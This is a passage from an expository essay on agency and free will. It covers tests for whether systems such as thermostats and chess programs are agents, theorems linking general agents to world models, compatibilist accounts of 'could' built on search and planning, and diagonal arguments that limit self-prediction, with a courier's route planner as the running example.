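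The thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater started cooling it. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and his colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training has ended. The slot-machine network with a memory would be an exception, since it changes machines after about five failures even with its weights frozen.

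The definition also separates the chess program from the lookup table. If the rules changed so that pawns could move backwards, and somebody entered the new rule into the program, its search would find different moves. The table contains no rules to edit, so its makers would have to run the program again and print a new table. The table is therefore an agent only together with its makers. Similarly, if aspartate became a sign of poison, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, but natural selection would eventually favour bacteria that didn't. The tree's responses to light are also mostly inherited.

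*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", to distinguish it from claims about consciousness. It seems the best of the tests so far, though it relies on the system being aware of the change. We can tell a person that the rules of chess have changed, and entering a new rule into a program is much the same. But we could also rewire the thermostat to suit the faulty heater, and it isn't obvious why this counts as building a new thermostat rather than informing the old one.

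The tests give the following results, several of which are open to argument.

| | Feedback | Compares options | Easily changed target | Simpler to describe by a goal | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Yes | Perhaps | No | Unclear | Mostly not |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Unclear | Probably not |
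| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if given the new rules |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

### Does good behaviour require a world model?

We could learn more about a system's internal structure from behavioural tests if good enough behaviour required a particular kind of structure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such behaviour doesn't require a world model, because the world is its own best model and a machine can respond to it directly.

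The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, appears to contradict him. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model.

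But the policy could also do the same thing in every state. Suppose a tank overflows unless its valve is open, whatever the weather. A valve jammed open regulates the tank perfectly, and by this interpretation it is a model of the weather, even though its position never changes.

Richens and his colleagues prove a stronger theorem by requiring the agent to achieve many different goals. Their assumptions are as follows:

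- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent can see the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- The agent can take on any goal made up of at most $n$ steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

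Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, we can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for $n = 101$ and 0.007 for $n = 10{,}001$. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

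The proof gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a sticky button opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and we want to learn this figure from an agent that acts perfectly. We ask it to press the button ten times and aim for either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$, showing its choice by its first action. The chance of at most two successes is 38 per cent, so for $k = 2$ the agent aims for more. The chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so for $k = 3$ it aims for at most three. Because its choice switches between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, we can infer that the button works between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With a hundred presses, the same method narrows the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent.

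Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

An agent doesn't have to know everything about its environment. If $P$ is 0.001, the error bound for $n = 101$ is almost five times $P$, so the agent may know very little about rare events. An agent whose goals all concern the very next state need not have a model, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. The theorem doesn't cover our chess program either, since the program has only one goal and captured pieces don't return to the board.

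*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that act partly at random. For agents that act partly at random, $\delta$ has to be less than a half. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin to decide between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$", then do its best. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best possible, but we would learn nothing about the button from its choices.

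Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "three successes in ten presses" is a single goal that covers 120 different sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals that offer only two sequences, and the error shrinks faster than in the original proof as the goals get longer, roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ for goals of length $n$.

### Why a world model does not imply search

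Richens and his colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. An agent has a world model in the theorem's sense if its choices contain enough information for somebody else to work out the probabilities. Suppose we wrote a lookup table with a good action for every situation and every goal up to some length. We could recover the same probabilities by questioning the table as we questioned the agent with the button. So the table contains a world model in this sense, although it never predicts anything or compares two actions.

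A system can make predictions without searching. A weather-forecasting program has a model of the atmosphere but no objective and no actions to choose between. If we add an objective and a set of actions, the system may still compute the best action directly, without trying out alternatives, much as Gauss-Jordan elimination solves linear equations.

Altair's agent structure problem is the more general question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, with parts such as a world model, an objective and a search. If the system can be any size, it doesn't need these parts, because a large enough lookup table can produce the same behaviour. Altair therefore limits the length of the system's description, which severely restricts tables. If a machine receives one yes-or-no signal every second, a table that covers every possible minute of signals needs $2^{60}$ entries,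 about a billion billion, while a program that plans its response may be short.

Even if tables are ruled out, a system might use a moderately long collection of rules of thumb instead of search, as Vendrov expects of trained networks. A proof that search is necessary would have to show that any such collection either fails in some of the environments or is longer than a search that does equally well. The problem is open, and the answer may depend on how varied the environments are, since a thermostat works well in ordinary rooms without search.

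### Is agency in the system or in the description?

The verdict on the thermostat changed when we included its designers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame, because each of the properties that earlier writers thought essential to agency depends on the frame.

Xabier Barandiaran and others proposed one set of such properties in 2009. On their account, an agent has to set itself apart as an individual, it has to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings more than the surroundings are, and those interactions have to be subject to some norm, such as staying alive. Bacteria meet all three conditions. But we can treat either the single cell or the whole colony as the individual, and that choice may change what counts as the source of an interaction or as its norm.

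In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as a system that processes information and models its surroundings for use in later interactions. They accept that whether an ant or the whole anthill is the agent depends on the scale we are interested in. An atom could qualify if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing. They also allow that one electron could in principle be an agent, which suggests that their definition is too broad.

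*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) speculatively proposes a way to calculate the boundary of an agent. It defines the agent as the smallest part of the world that maximises goal-directed work per unit of information processed. The calculation still requires someone to specify which work counts as goal-directed.

Agency can be frame-dependent without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train moves at one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and we can measure both. Similarly, once we have said whether "the thermostat" includes its designers, we can test whether it adapts to a faulty heater. Desmond takes a similar view of organisms. He thinks whether we should call a behaviour agential depends on the evidence we have, but the behaviour itself limits which explanations are good.

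Orseau's test depends more strongly on the observer. Two people could agree about the boundary, the inputs and every move the triangle makes, and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they started with different lists of possible descriptions. More observations will often lead them to agree, but the thermostat could remain a borderline case however long they watched it, because its two descriptions predict the same behaviour.

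## How a deterministic search can have options

A chess program will generally make the same move whenever it gets the same position and settings, yet it still seems natural to say that it had other moves. The courier raises the same puzzle if determinism is true, because the past and the laws of nature then rule out the other two routes. A program simple enough to follow step by step can help show what it means to have these other options.

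### A planner on a small map

Forward chaining is a planning method from the early days of AI. The program starts from where it is and builds a set of places it has found a way to reach. Suppose the courier's planner has the following map, which includes a lighthouse on an island with no road to it.

| From | Action | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Join the motorway | Motorway | 10 |
| Yard | Join the ring road | Ring road | 5 |
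| Yard | Drive into town | Town centre | 15 |
| Motorway | Take the depot exit | Depot | 30 |
| Ring road | Take the depot exit | Depot | 20 |
| Town centre | Follow the canal | Depot | 20 |
| Town centre | Turn left | Station | 5 |

The program first labels the yard "reachable". It goes through the actions available there and gives the same label to each place they lead to: the motorway, the ring road and the town centre. None of these is the goal, which is the depot, so it repeats the step from all three and labels the depot and the station. The program now has a plan. The lighthouse never gets the label, however long the program runs.

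Places get the label from the actions that lead to them, but the program has to assume that the label applies to the actions available at the yard. It can't check whether the van will join the motorway before working out where the motorway leads, because the van's route depends on the program's answer.

A planner that stops at the first plan it finds might send the van along the motorway. A planner with an objective adds up the times for all three routes, gets 40, 25 and 35 minutes, and returns the ring road. It returns the same route every time we run it with this map. The town centre still keeps its label, which is correct because a van that drove into town would get there in 15 minutes.

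### What "could" reports

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, argues that when people say they could do something, they are referring to this label. He begins with how a search has to work. To return the best of three routes, a program must work out what would follow from each, so two of its calculations concern journeys the van won't make. A search can't save time by evaluating only the route it will return. This applies only to searches, and the delivery firm's printed table gives good answers without considering any alternatives.

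It follows that the planner doesn't have its answer until it finishes. A second computer could run the same program a minute earlier and print the result, but the planner itself, halfway through, has some labelled routes and no decision. (There are also proofs that a decision maker can't always predict its own decision.)

Yudkowsky next claims that if a person's brain runs a search of this kind, the town route will simply seem open to them, and they won't experience the label as a label. He compares this with probability. A coin under somebody's hand is already heads or tails, and "one half" describes what we know about it, but we easily talk as if the probability were a property of the coin.

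On this account, "I could drive through town" means that the speaker has found actions that would lead there. The courier can say this truthfully even if physics allows only the ring road. Yudkowsky thinks people find determinism disturbing because they translate "only one thing can happen" into the terms of their own planning, where it means that every action but one is labelled "impossible". The brain does use such a label, as in one of his examples, a puzzle where we have to cover at least one of three 24-square boards with 12 dominoes. If we colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino covers one square of each colour, but two of the boards have unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares. We can therefore rule out every arrangement on those boards without trying any. The courier's brain hasn't ruled out the town route in this way.

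Yudkowsky accepts both that he could jump off a cliff and that it is physically impossible that he will. He has no doubt that he won't jump, so the truth of "could" doesn't depend on being undecided. Indecision does matter for the feeling of freedom, which Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) traces to having several actions with the label and not yet knowing which one you will take. The feeling can therefore be absent in a jail cell, and also when one option is so much better that you never hesitate.

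The label can be wrong. If a crane fell across the canal road at half past seven, the planner will still label the depot reachable through town, and a courier who says "I could go through town" is mistaken. So the sentence is partly about the courier's brain, but it also implies that the label is correct.

Yudkowsky resists this a little. He asks readers to describe the physical difference between a table with three apples that could have four and one that couldn't, and takes the difficulty as a clue that possibility is in the mind. One reader answered with a table wired to a bomb that goes off if anybody adds weight. That table couldn't hold four apples because of its wiring, but the reader added that we must leave the bomb connected when we imagine the fourth apple. Possibility therefore seems to depend on both the world and what we decide to hold fixed.

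Another reader, Joseph Knecht, objected that Yudkowsky's explanation of "could" was circular, because "reachable" means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky offered to call the label "fizzbin" instead. The explanation is not circular, because a program running on deterministic transistors can attach the label using only a list of actions and their consequences, without any notion of possibility.

### "Could if I wanted" and "might"

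"Could" can also express probability, which is easy to confuse with this use. Most people can truthfully say "I could have a heart attack at any time", but not "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The first means that a heart attack has some probability, and the second would mean that the speaker knew how to cause one. Jumping off the cliff is the reverse case, since it has the label but almost no probability.

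The two uses tend to go together while we are making up our minds. A courier who is still comparing the town route with the ring road must think there is some chance of taking the town route, or the comparison would be pointless. Once the courier has decided on the ring road, that chance disappears, but the town route is just as reachable as before. Uncertainty about a decision also doesn't show that the decision was random. Yudkowsky argues that randomness would reduce the courier's control, because the reasons for preferring the ring road would no longer determine which way the van went.

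### Cutting the wires

The crane and the bomb suggest that we need an account of what makes a "could" statement correct. McCarthy and Hayes had already given one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that could show it had alternatives without denying that it was a deterministic machine.

"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" treats the world as a set of machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its outgoing wires and feed in signals of our own. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it. We ignore the internal workings that determine which signals the machine actually sends.

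In their example, three machines each hold a number that starts at 0. At each step, the second machine's number changes by

$$a_2 \leftarrow a_2 + s_1 + 2s_3,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are signals from the first and third machines. The first machine sends a 2 at the start and a 1 at every later step. The third always sends 0. The second machine's number therefore runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. If we cut the first machine's wire and send a 1 at the start, the number does become 1. So the first machine can put the second in state 1, but it won't. The third machine can't, because the first has already added 2 by then and no signal is negative. McCarthy (2000) later summed up the idea as "I can, but I won't".

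What a person can do depends on where we cut the chain from decision to movement. If we cut at the joints and supply any movements we like, most people can jump over a building. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, they can't make that jump, but anyone can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would do it. If we cut further in, where decisions reach the rest of the brain, a person can't dial the president's secret number unless they know it. We could keep moving the cut inward until people can do only what they actually do, but McCarthy and Hayes point out that this notion of "can" would be superfluous. They don't look for a single best place to cut.

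The results also depend on how we divide the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people, while the other sees one machine made of all the heads and another made of all the bodies. The first Martian can reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will go on doing so after the meeting. McCarthy and Hayes also argue, by counting the possible systems, that few can be split into two parts with only a few signals between them, so a system that allows one such split is very unlikely to allow a different one. This gives us good reason to think our usual division into people and things is the right one, though their argument is only a sketch.

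### Deterministic choosers

This sense of "can" applies even to a thrown rock, because it depends only on an object's place in the system. In Computational Complexity's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the AI researcher David McAllester proposes that a chess program could move a pawn if the move is one of its legal options. A reader replied that a rock would then have the option of flying in another direction. But McAllester had also said that the program considers its options, which a rock doesn't do.

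McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, makes this the criterion. He divides a decision into two parts. The first lists the available actions and what each would lead to, without saying which will happen, so it describes a future that branches. The second picks a branch:

$$\text{Choose}(a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if the agent prefers Result}(a_1, s) \text{ to Result}(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

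McCarthy's example is greedy John, who can get two million dollars by one action or one million by another. The list of actions and their results leaves both options open, but once we add the rule that John chooses the action that brings him more money, we can deduce that he will take the two million. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have the list and haven't yet applied the rule.

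A noughts-and-crosses program has this kind of free will if it compares moves, but not if it looks them up in a table, even if it plays the same moves either way. McCarthy gives the real example of Ken Thompson's chess programs, which use tables to play endings with five or fewer pieces.

Since behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter, McCarthy suggests an experiment that would at least be good evidence. An ape pulls a lever to push a prize off the left or right side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands near the ape or near a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without trial and error, it is probably following the prize in its mind, because a memorised rule for each practised arrangement wouldn't cover the new ones.

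McCarthy differs slightly from Daniel Dennett, who argues in *Freedom Evolves* that many events are avoidable even in a deterministic world. For example, animals that evolve a blink reflex can avoid some eye injuries. McCarthy thinks the reflex involves no free will, but that an animal would have some if it weighed the risk to its eyes before pushing through a bush. Dennett told McCarthy that he didn't attribute significant free will to the reflex either, so they differ mostly in emphasis.

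The computer scientist Gary Drescher also tries to reconcile a mechanical universe with genuine choice in *Good and Real*. He gave a short version of the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a computer simulation in which the program fixes everything that will happen. An agent in it can go right to some fruit or left over a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and goes right. It never falls, partly because it worked out what would happen if it went left. Drescher argues that saying no choice took place because the outcome was fixed is like saying a computer didn't really add up some numbers because their sum was fixed.

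This also answers the fatalist who sees no point in deliberating because the future is already settled. An agent that stopped comparing routes for that reason would fall off more cliffs than one that kept comparing them, even though falling and reaching food would be equally determined outcomes.

### The consequence argument

Many philosophers would accept all this and still deny that the courier could have gone another way. The best-known argument is Peter van Inwagen's, from a 1975 paper that Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, reprints. He developed it further in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Let $H$ be the complete state of the world at some moment in the year 1500, and let $L$ be the laws of nature. Applied to the courier, the argument is roughly this:

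1. If determinism is true, $H$ and $L$ together entail that the courier takes the ring road.
2. Nobody alive today has any choice about $H$.
3. Nobody has any choice about $L$.
4. If we have no choice about certain facts, we have no choice about anything they jointly entail.
5. So if determinism is true, the courier has no choice about taking the ring road.

An older school of compatibilists rejects step 4. They take "the courier has a choice about it" to mean that it would have been different if the courier had wanted it to be. The van would have gone through town if the courier had wanted to drive that way, but wanting a different year 1500 or different laws would have changed neither. On this reading steps 2 and 3 are true and the conclusion is false, so step 4 must fail. Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" puts him in this group, and one reader told him that his position was almost exactly what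 philosophers call classical compatibilism.

A standard difficulty for this reading is compulsion. Someone with a paralysing fear of bridges would cross one if they wanted to, but can't bring themselves to want to, so it seems wrong to say that they could cross. McCarthy and Hayes can handle this case by moving the cut. The person's legs could carry them over, but the part of their mind that decides can't overcome the fear. McCarthy and Hayes would still have to explain why we should cut there for this person and further out for the courier.

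Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a more technical problem with step 4 in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a coin. I had no choice about its not landing heads, since I couldn't have made sure of heads, and the same is true of tails. But I did have a choice about its landing neither way, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the point and repaired his argument with a stricter definition of having no choice, so the counterexample alone doesn't answer the argument about the courier.

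David Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that, if determinism is true, either the past or the laws would have been different had the courier gone through town. Lewis thinks it is most natural to imagine the past unchanged until shortly before the decision, when a few neurons fire in a way that our laws forbid. Everything afterwards follows those laws. This small "miracle" comes before the drive through town, so the drive doesn't cause it.

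Lewis therefore distinguishes two abilities. One is the ability to do something that would itself break a law or cause a break, such as driving faster than light. The courier doesn't have this ability. The other is the ability to do something such that, if the courier had done it, a law would already have failed. Lewis thinks the courier may well have this second ability, and that it requires no special powers. If "no choice" in step 3 rules out both abilities, he rejects step 3. If it rules out only the first, he accepts step 3 but rejects step 4, since the courier can cause the van to go through town without being able to cause a break in the laws.

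Drescher's position conflicts with step 2. He divides the possible states of the universe a billion years ago into those that lead, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being up now and those that don't. If he raises his hand, the universe was in a state of the first kind, and if he lowers it, the second. He can't change or cause that past state. But in a deterministic universe he can't change what he is about to do either, and he concludes that he has as much choice about which kind of state it was as about whether to raise his hand. This is the hardest of the replies to accept, since most of us think having a choice about something requires some influence over it.

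The planner sets the action to "drive into town" and works forwards from there, leaving the rest of the map as it is, so it doesn't need to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. Knecht also objected that if determinism makes it impossible for the courier to want the town route, then "if I wanted" is no better than "if 1 = 2", from which anything follows. Yudkowsky replied that the two differ only in what we know, since it is obvious that 1 isn't 2, but we don't know which decision is determined until we make it. The planner's method suggests a better answer, because setting the action to "drive into town" gives one definite result, a trip of 35 minutes. The problem can return, though, if the agent can prove what it will do.

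The consequence argument does establish that if we hold the whole past and the laws fixed, a courier whose actions are determined could only have taken the ring road. Compatibilists can grant this and deny that we use "could" in that sense when making decisions. The search account supports them, because a planner that tried to consider only what was possible in that strict sense would have to know its decision before making it.

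### Options for agents but not for particles

The philosopher Christian List defends the stronger claim, most fully in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), that alternative possibilities really do exist, but only at the level at which we describe agents. Suppose the courier's situation at eight o'clock is compatible with three exact physical states, each with only one possible future.

| Exact physical state | Description of the agent | What follows |
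|---|---|---|
| A | Undecided, wants to arrive early | Ring road |
| B | Undecided, wants to arrive early | Ring road |
| C | Undecided, wants to arrive early | Town |

Physics is deterministic in this example, but the description of the agent is the same in all three rows and is compatible with either route. List holds that "the courier could have gone through town" belongs to this level of description, as do statements about beliefs and intentions. He would therefore accept step 1 of the consequence argument as a statement about physical states, but not as one about the courier's psychological history and the regularities of psychology.

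One objection is that the world is in only one of the three states, so if it is in state A, the town route seems open only because the description leaves out detail. List answers that descriptions of agents don't just reflect our ignorance, because we can't explain human behaviour without them, and we normally accept as real whatever our best explanations require. A tossed coin also has two possible futures at its own level of description, but it doesn't have free will on List's account, because he also requires intentions and control over one's actions.

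List and the search theorists disagree about some cases. Our route planner is deterministic even when we describe it as a program, since the map and the objective determine its answer. If that is the right level for describing it as an agent, List must say that it has no alternatives, while Yudkowsky and McCarthy would say it has three. They would also disagree about the courier who would never drive off a cliff, if a full description of the courier's motives already rules out doing so. In these cases the search account is closer to ordinary speech, because we would normally say that a courier with a decisive reason for taking the ring road still had other routes.

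### Mars and the options nobody considers

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that the kind of possibility it describes was only ignorance. Someone who knows no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After studying astronomy, the same person could still say that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, but this means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different.

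On the search account, the courier's planner has options and Mars doesn't, because the planner compares routes and nothing in Mars compares orbits. The planner calculates that the town route takes 35 minutes and the ring road 25. If roadworks raise the ring road's time to 45 minutes, it returns the town route instead. The difference between the planner and Mars remains even when someone has calculated what each will do. An astronomer who has calculated the orbit doesn't need the other positions to explain where Mars is, but someone who has calculated the courier's decision still needs the town route's time to explain it.

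The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the harder problem that clever searches list very few possibilities. Nobody deciding how to spend the afternoon considers jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, although we would say that they could. If options are what the search lists, a slow program that tries everything has more options than a fast one that finds the same answer. People list especially few. A chess master told McAllester in the 1980s that he usually considered two or three moves, though a typical position allows about thirty.

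Aaronson suggested defining options by the space of possibilities instead of by the algorithm that searches it. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" is similar, because it covers every sequence of outputs, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The search account is compatible with this only if we drop the claim that "I could" always reports a label already in the head. "I could" is better understood as reporting what the search would find if it considered the action. People seem to use both standards. As McCarthy points out, we sometimes say "I could do that, but I really can't" about an action that we dismissed early because its consequences were obviously bad.

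### A rewired brain

Knecht's most serious objection was about control. Suppose somebody installs hardware in your brain that takes it over completely and makes it do their deliberating, and your body then commits a murder. Your brain searched over several actions and picked one. If that is all a choice requires, you chose to kill, which Knecht found hard to accept.

One reader asked whether it would still be your brain. Another argued that such a thorough takeover would destroy you, so somebody else would be choosing with your body. That may be right, but the argument doesn't apply to smaller changes. Suppose somebody alters only how much the courier values other people's safety and leaves all memories and other traits alone. The courier wakes up, compares the three routes and picks one that involves driving past a school at high speed. It is hard to say that the courier has ceased to exist,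 and the search runs as it always did.

*The Ultimate Source* suggests a reply. Yudkowsky argues that a decision has many causes, none of them the single true one, so an upbringing can contribute to a choice without replacing it. If you had the same brain but a different childhood, you would do the same thing. He adds that nobody could be the ultimate source of their own decisions, because they would have to create their own character without already having one. Even a woman who travelled back in time and built herself from atoms would do so with a character she hadn't chosen.

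These points work well against the idea that parents make our decisions for us. But in the case of the altered courier, they imply that the tampering makes no difference, because the courier's present brain determines the action, no matter who produced that brain. Some compatibilists accept this. Others require that a person's values have the right kind of history, or that the person would endorse them on reflection. We can't tell from forward chaining which of them is right, so the objection still applies to any theory of responsibility built from search alone.

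### Choice without blame

Search theorists mostly don't attempt such a theory. McCarthy sets credit and blame aside in both of his papers, and says that praise and blame need more structure than his simple free will provides. He was interested in choices that people and robots can use. He points out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not the freedom that some philosophers hope to find in quantum mechanics.

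*Determinism and Luck* argues against going any further. If determinism is true, physical causes outside my control fix which considerations occur to me and how much weight I give them. My deliberation is then as mechanical as an adding machine, and I can't direct it. Drescher's comparison with addition answers only part of this argument. By his reasoning, a deterministic brain really chooses, just as an adding machine really adds. But nobody blames an adding machine for its answer, so the comparison gives no reason to blame the courier.

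Responsibility may not depend on having options. *My Way Replies* describes an argument that starts from Frankfurt's cases, which are meant to show that a lack of alternatives doesn't by itself excuse anyone. In one case, Alice chooses to shoot Bob, but a chip would have made her shoot him if she hadn't. If these cases succeed, explaining how a determined agent can have options won't settle whether that agent is responsible. Responsibility may not require comparing options either. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that we hold people responsible for forgetting an important duty, although they never compared remembering it with forgetting it.

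## Why a decision maker cannot always foresee its own decision

For some decision makers, every forecast they hear of their own decision will turn out to be false, even if determinism is true. This is puzzling because determinism seems to imply that a forecaster who knows every detail of a courier's brain and the morning's traffic could always tell the courier which route the van will take, even while the courier is still comparing routes.

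### A machine that does the opposite

A driverless van could be programmed to read a forecast of whether it will turn left or right, and then turn the other way. No forecast we give it can be correct, even though the van is deterministic. Anyone who knows which forecast the van is about to read can still predict its turn correctly, as long as the van doesn't read that prediction too.

More generally, let $r(p)$ be what a machine does after reading the forecast $p$. The forecast is correct only if $r(p) = p$. With two actions, a machine can react in four ways: always turn left, always turn right, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last has no correct forecast. With three routes there are 27 possible reactions, of which 8 have no correct forecast. The argument therefore applies only to machines that learn the forecast and always do something other than what it says. A courier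 who will take the ring road regardless of the forecast can be told a correct one.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) considers a forecaster who tries to allow for the courier's reaction to the forecast. If forecasting "town" would make the courier take the ring road, the forecaster can forecast "ring road" instead. But a contrary courier will then drive through town, so no number of revisions will make the forecast correct. *Forecast and event control* points out that the paradox disappears if nobody uses the forecast to alter what happens.

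According to *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013), the philosopher Karl Popper suggested in 1950 that paradoxes like those Kurt Gödel had found in logic could prevent a system from predicting its own future. In 1960 the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" for the person making it, even if the brain is deterministic, because believing a forecast would change the brain that the forecast describes. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) calls it strange that MacKay denied any connection with Gödel's theorem. The van example suggests he had a point, since we can see why the van's forecasts fail without any theorem about logic or computers.

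### Forecasting every program

We can keep forecasts away from the van, but a program might be able to work one out itself. Alan Turing used this idea in 1936 to show that there are problems no computer can solve, and Lloyd applies it to decisions.

Suppose someone has written a general forecaster $F$. Given any program $d$ and any yes-or-no question $k$, $F$ returns the answer $d$ will give, or "never" if $d$ will run forever without answering. Programs are text, so we can number them and use the same numbers for the questions. We then write a contrary program $C$. Given question $k$, $C$ runs $F(k, k)$, which forecasts how program $k$ would answer question $k$. $C$ answers no if the forecast is "yes", and yes otherwise.

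Here is how this might look for the first three programs.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Program 3 | Yes | Yes | Never answers |
| Contrary program | No | Yes | Yes |

The contrary program $C$ gives a different answer from program 1 on question 1, from program 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal, which is why people call this a diagonal argument. So $C$ can't be on the list of programs. But if $F$ exists, $C$ is an ordinary program and has to be on the list. Given its own number as input, $C$ runs $F(C, C)$ and then gives a different answer from the one forecast. So no such $F$ can exist.

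This proves that no single program can correctly forecast every program's answer to every question. Many programs are still easy to forecast, and the proof doesn't identify any ordinary decision that nobody can forecast. A forecaster can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "I don't know".

The proof assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with 10 bits of memory and no outside input has only 1,024 possible states, so it must stop or return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps. An outsider with a larger memory can always find out which it will do.

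### Decisions with a deadline

Lloyd's second result is meant for more realistic deciders, which have to answer within some number of steps $T$. The deadline can be longer for longer programs and questions. If a decider hasn't answered by then, he counts its answer as no. We can always forecast the answer by running the decider for $T$ steps, so the interesting question is whether we can forecast it faster.

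Suppose a general forecaster always finishes within the deadline. Then the contrary program can too, since it only has to run the forecaster and reverse the answer. That makes it one of the deciders, and giving it its own description as input leads to the same contradiction as before. So any general forecaster must sometimes take more than $T$ steps. Lloyd adds that about $T^2$ steps are enough for the contrary program.

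Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision takes longer than making it, and that anyone else who wants to know your decision has to work at least as hard as you did. His proof shows only that each general forecaster is too slow for some decisions, not that every decision is this hard to forecast. For example, if a program counts to a billion and then answers no, anyone who reads it can forecast the answer immediately.

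The result also concerns the number of steps, not seconds, so a computer that runs a thousand times faster than the courier's planner can carry out the same steps and finish first. Lloyd imagines a future computer that simulates a person's brain and announces their decision before they have made it.

Lloyd also proposes a test that deciders can give themselves. A decider is likely to believe it has free will if it reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, can at least partly simulate itself and others, and can't predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the requirements. The test is about whether a decider would believe it has free will, and Lloyd doesn't claim that passing it requires consciousness.

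### Giving odds on your own choice

A courier who can't be certain which route they will choose might still give odds for each one. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that people can give odds for the options they are currently choosing between. One of their arguments relies on the common view that your probability for an event is tied to the odds at which you would bet on it.

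Suppose each minute of driving costs the courier £1, so the ring road is £10 better than the town route. Somebody offers the courier a ticket that pays £15 if the van goes through town. The ticket makes the town route £5 better than the ring road, so the courier should be willing to pay up to £5 for the ticket. Paying £5 for a chance of £15 would normally indicate a probability of one in three. But the courier was going to take the ring road without the ticket and will certainly go through town with it, so the price reflects the terms of the bet rather than how likely the courier thought the town route was.

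Spohn and Levi also argued that these probabilities would be useless for making the choice. The planner compares 25 minutes with 35 and does not use the probability that it will pick either route.

Wlodek Rabinowicz considered both arguments and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek argued that it can be rational to assign probabilities to your options while you deliberate. Their view seems more convincing. A thermometer that heats a drop of water measures the drop's temperature badly, but the drop still has a temperature. Even if the odds don't help the courier choose a route, they may be useful for other things, such as telling the depot when to expect the van.

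Forecasting a probability can also avoid the diagonal argument. Suppose the contrary van is given a forecast that it will turn left with probability $p$, and then turns left with probability $1 - p$. A forecast of one half is correct. No forecast is correct if the van instead always turns right when $p$ is at least one half and left when it is lower, but some formal methods use similar randomness to let agents predict themselves consistently.

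### Processes without a shortcut

Lloyd's theorem covers all deciders together, so it doesn't settle whether one particular process can be predicted quickly. For example, if a lamp is on now and switches between on and off every second, we can work out that it will be on after a million seconds without watching it. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding the result requires simulating essentially every step.

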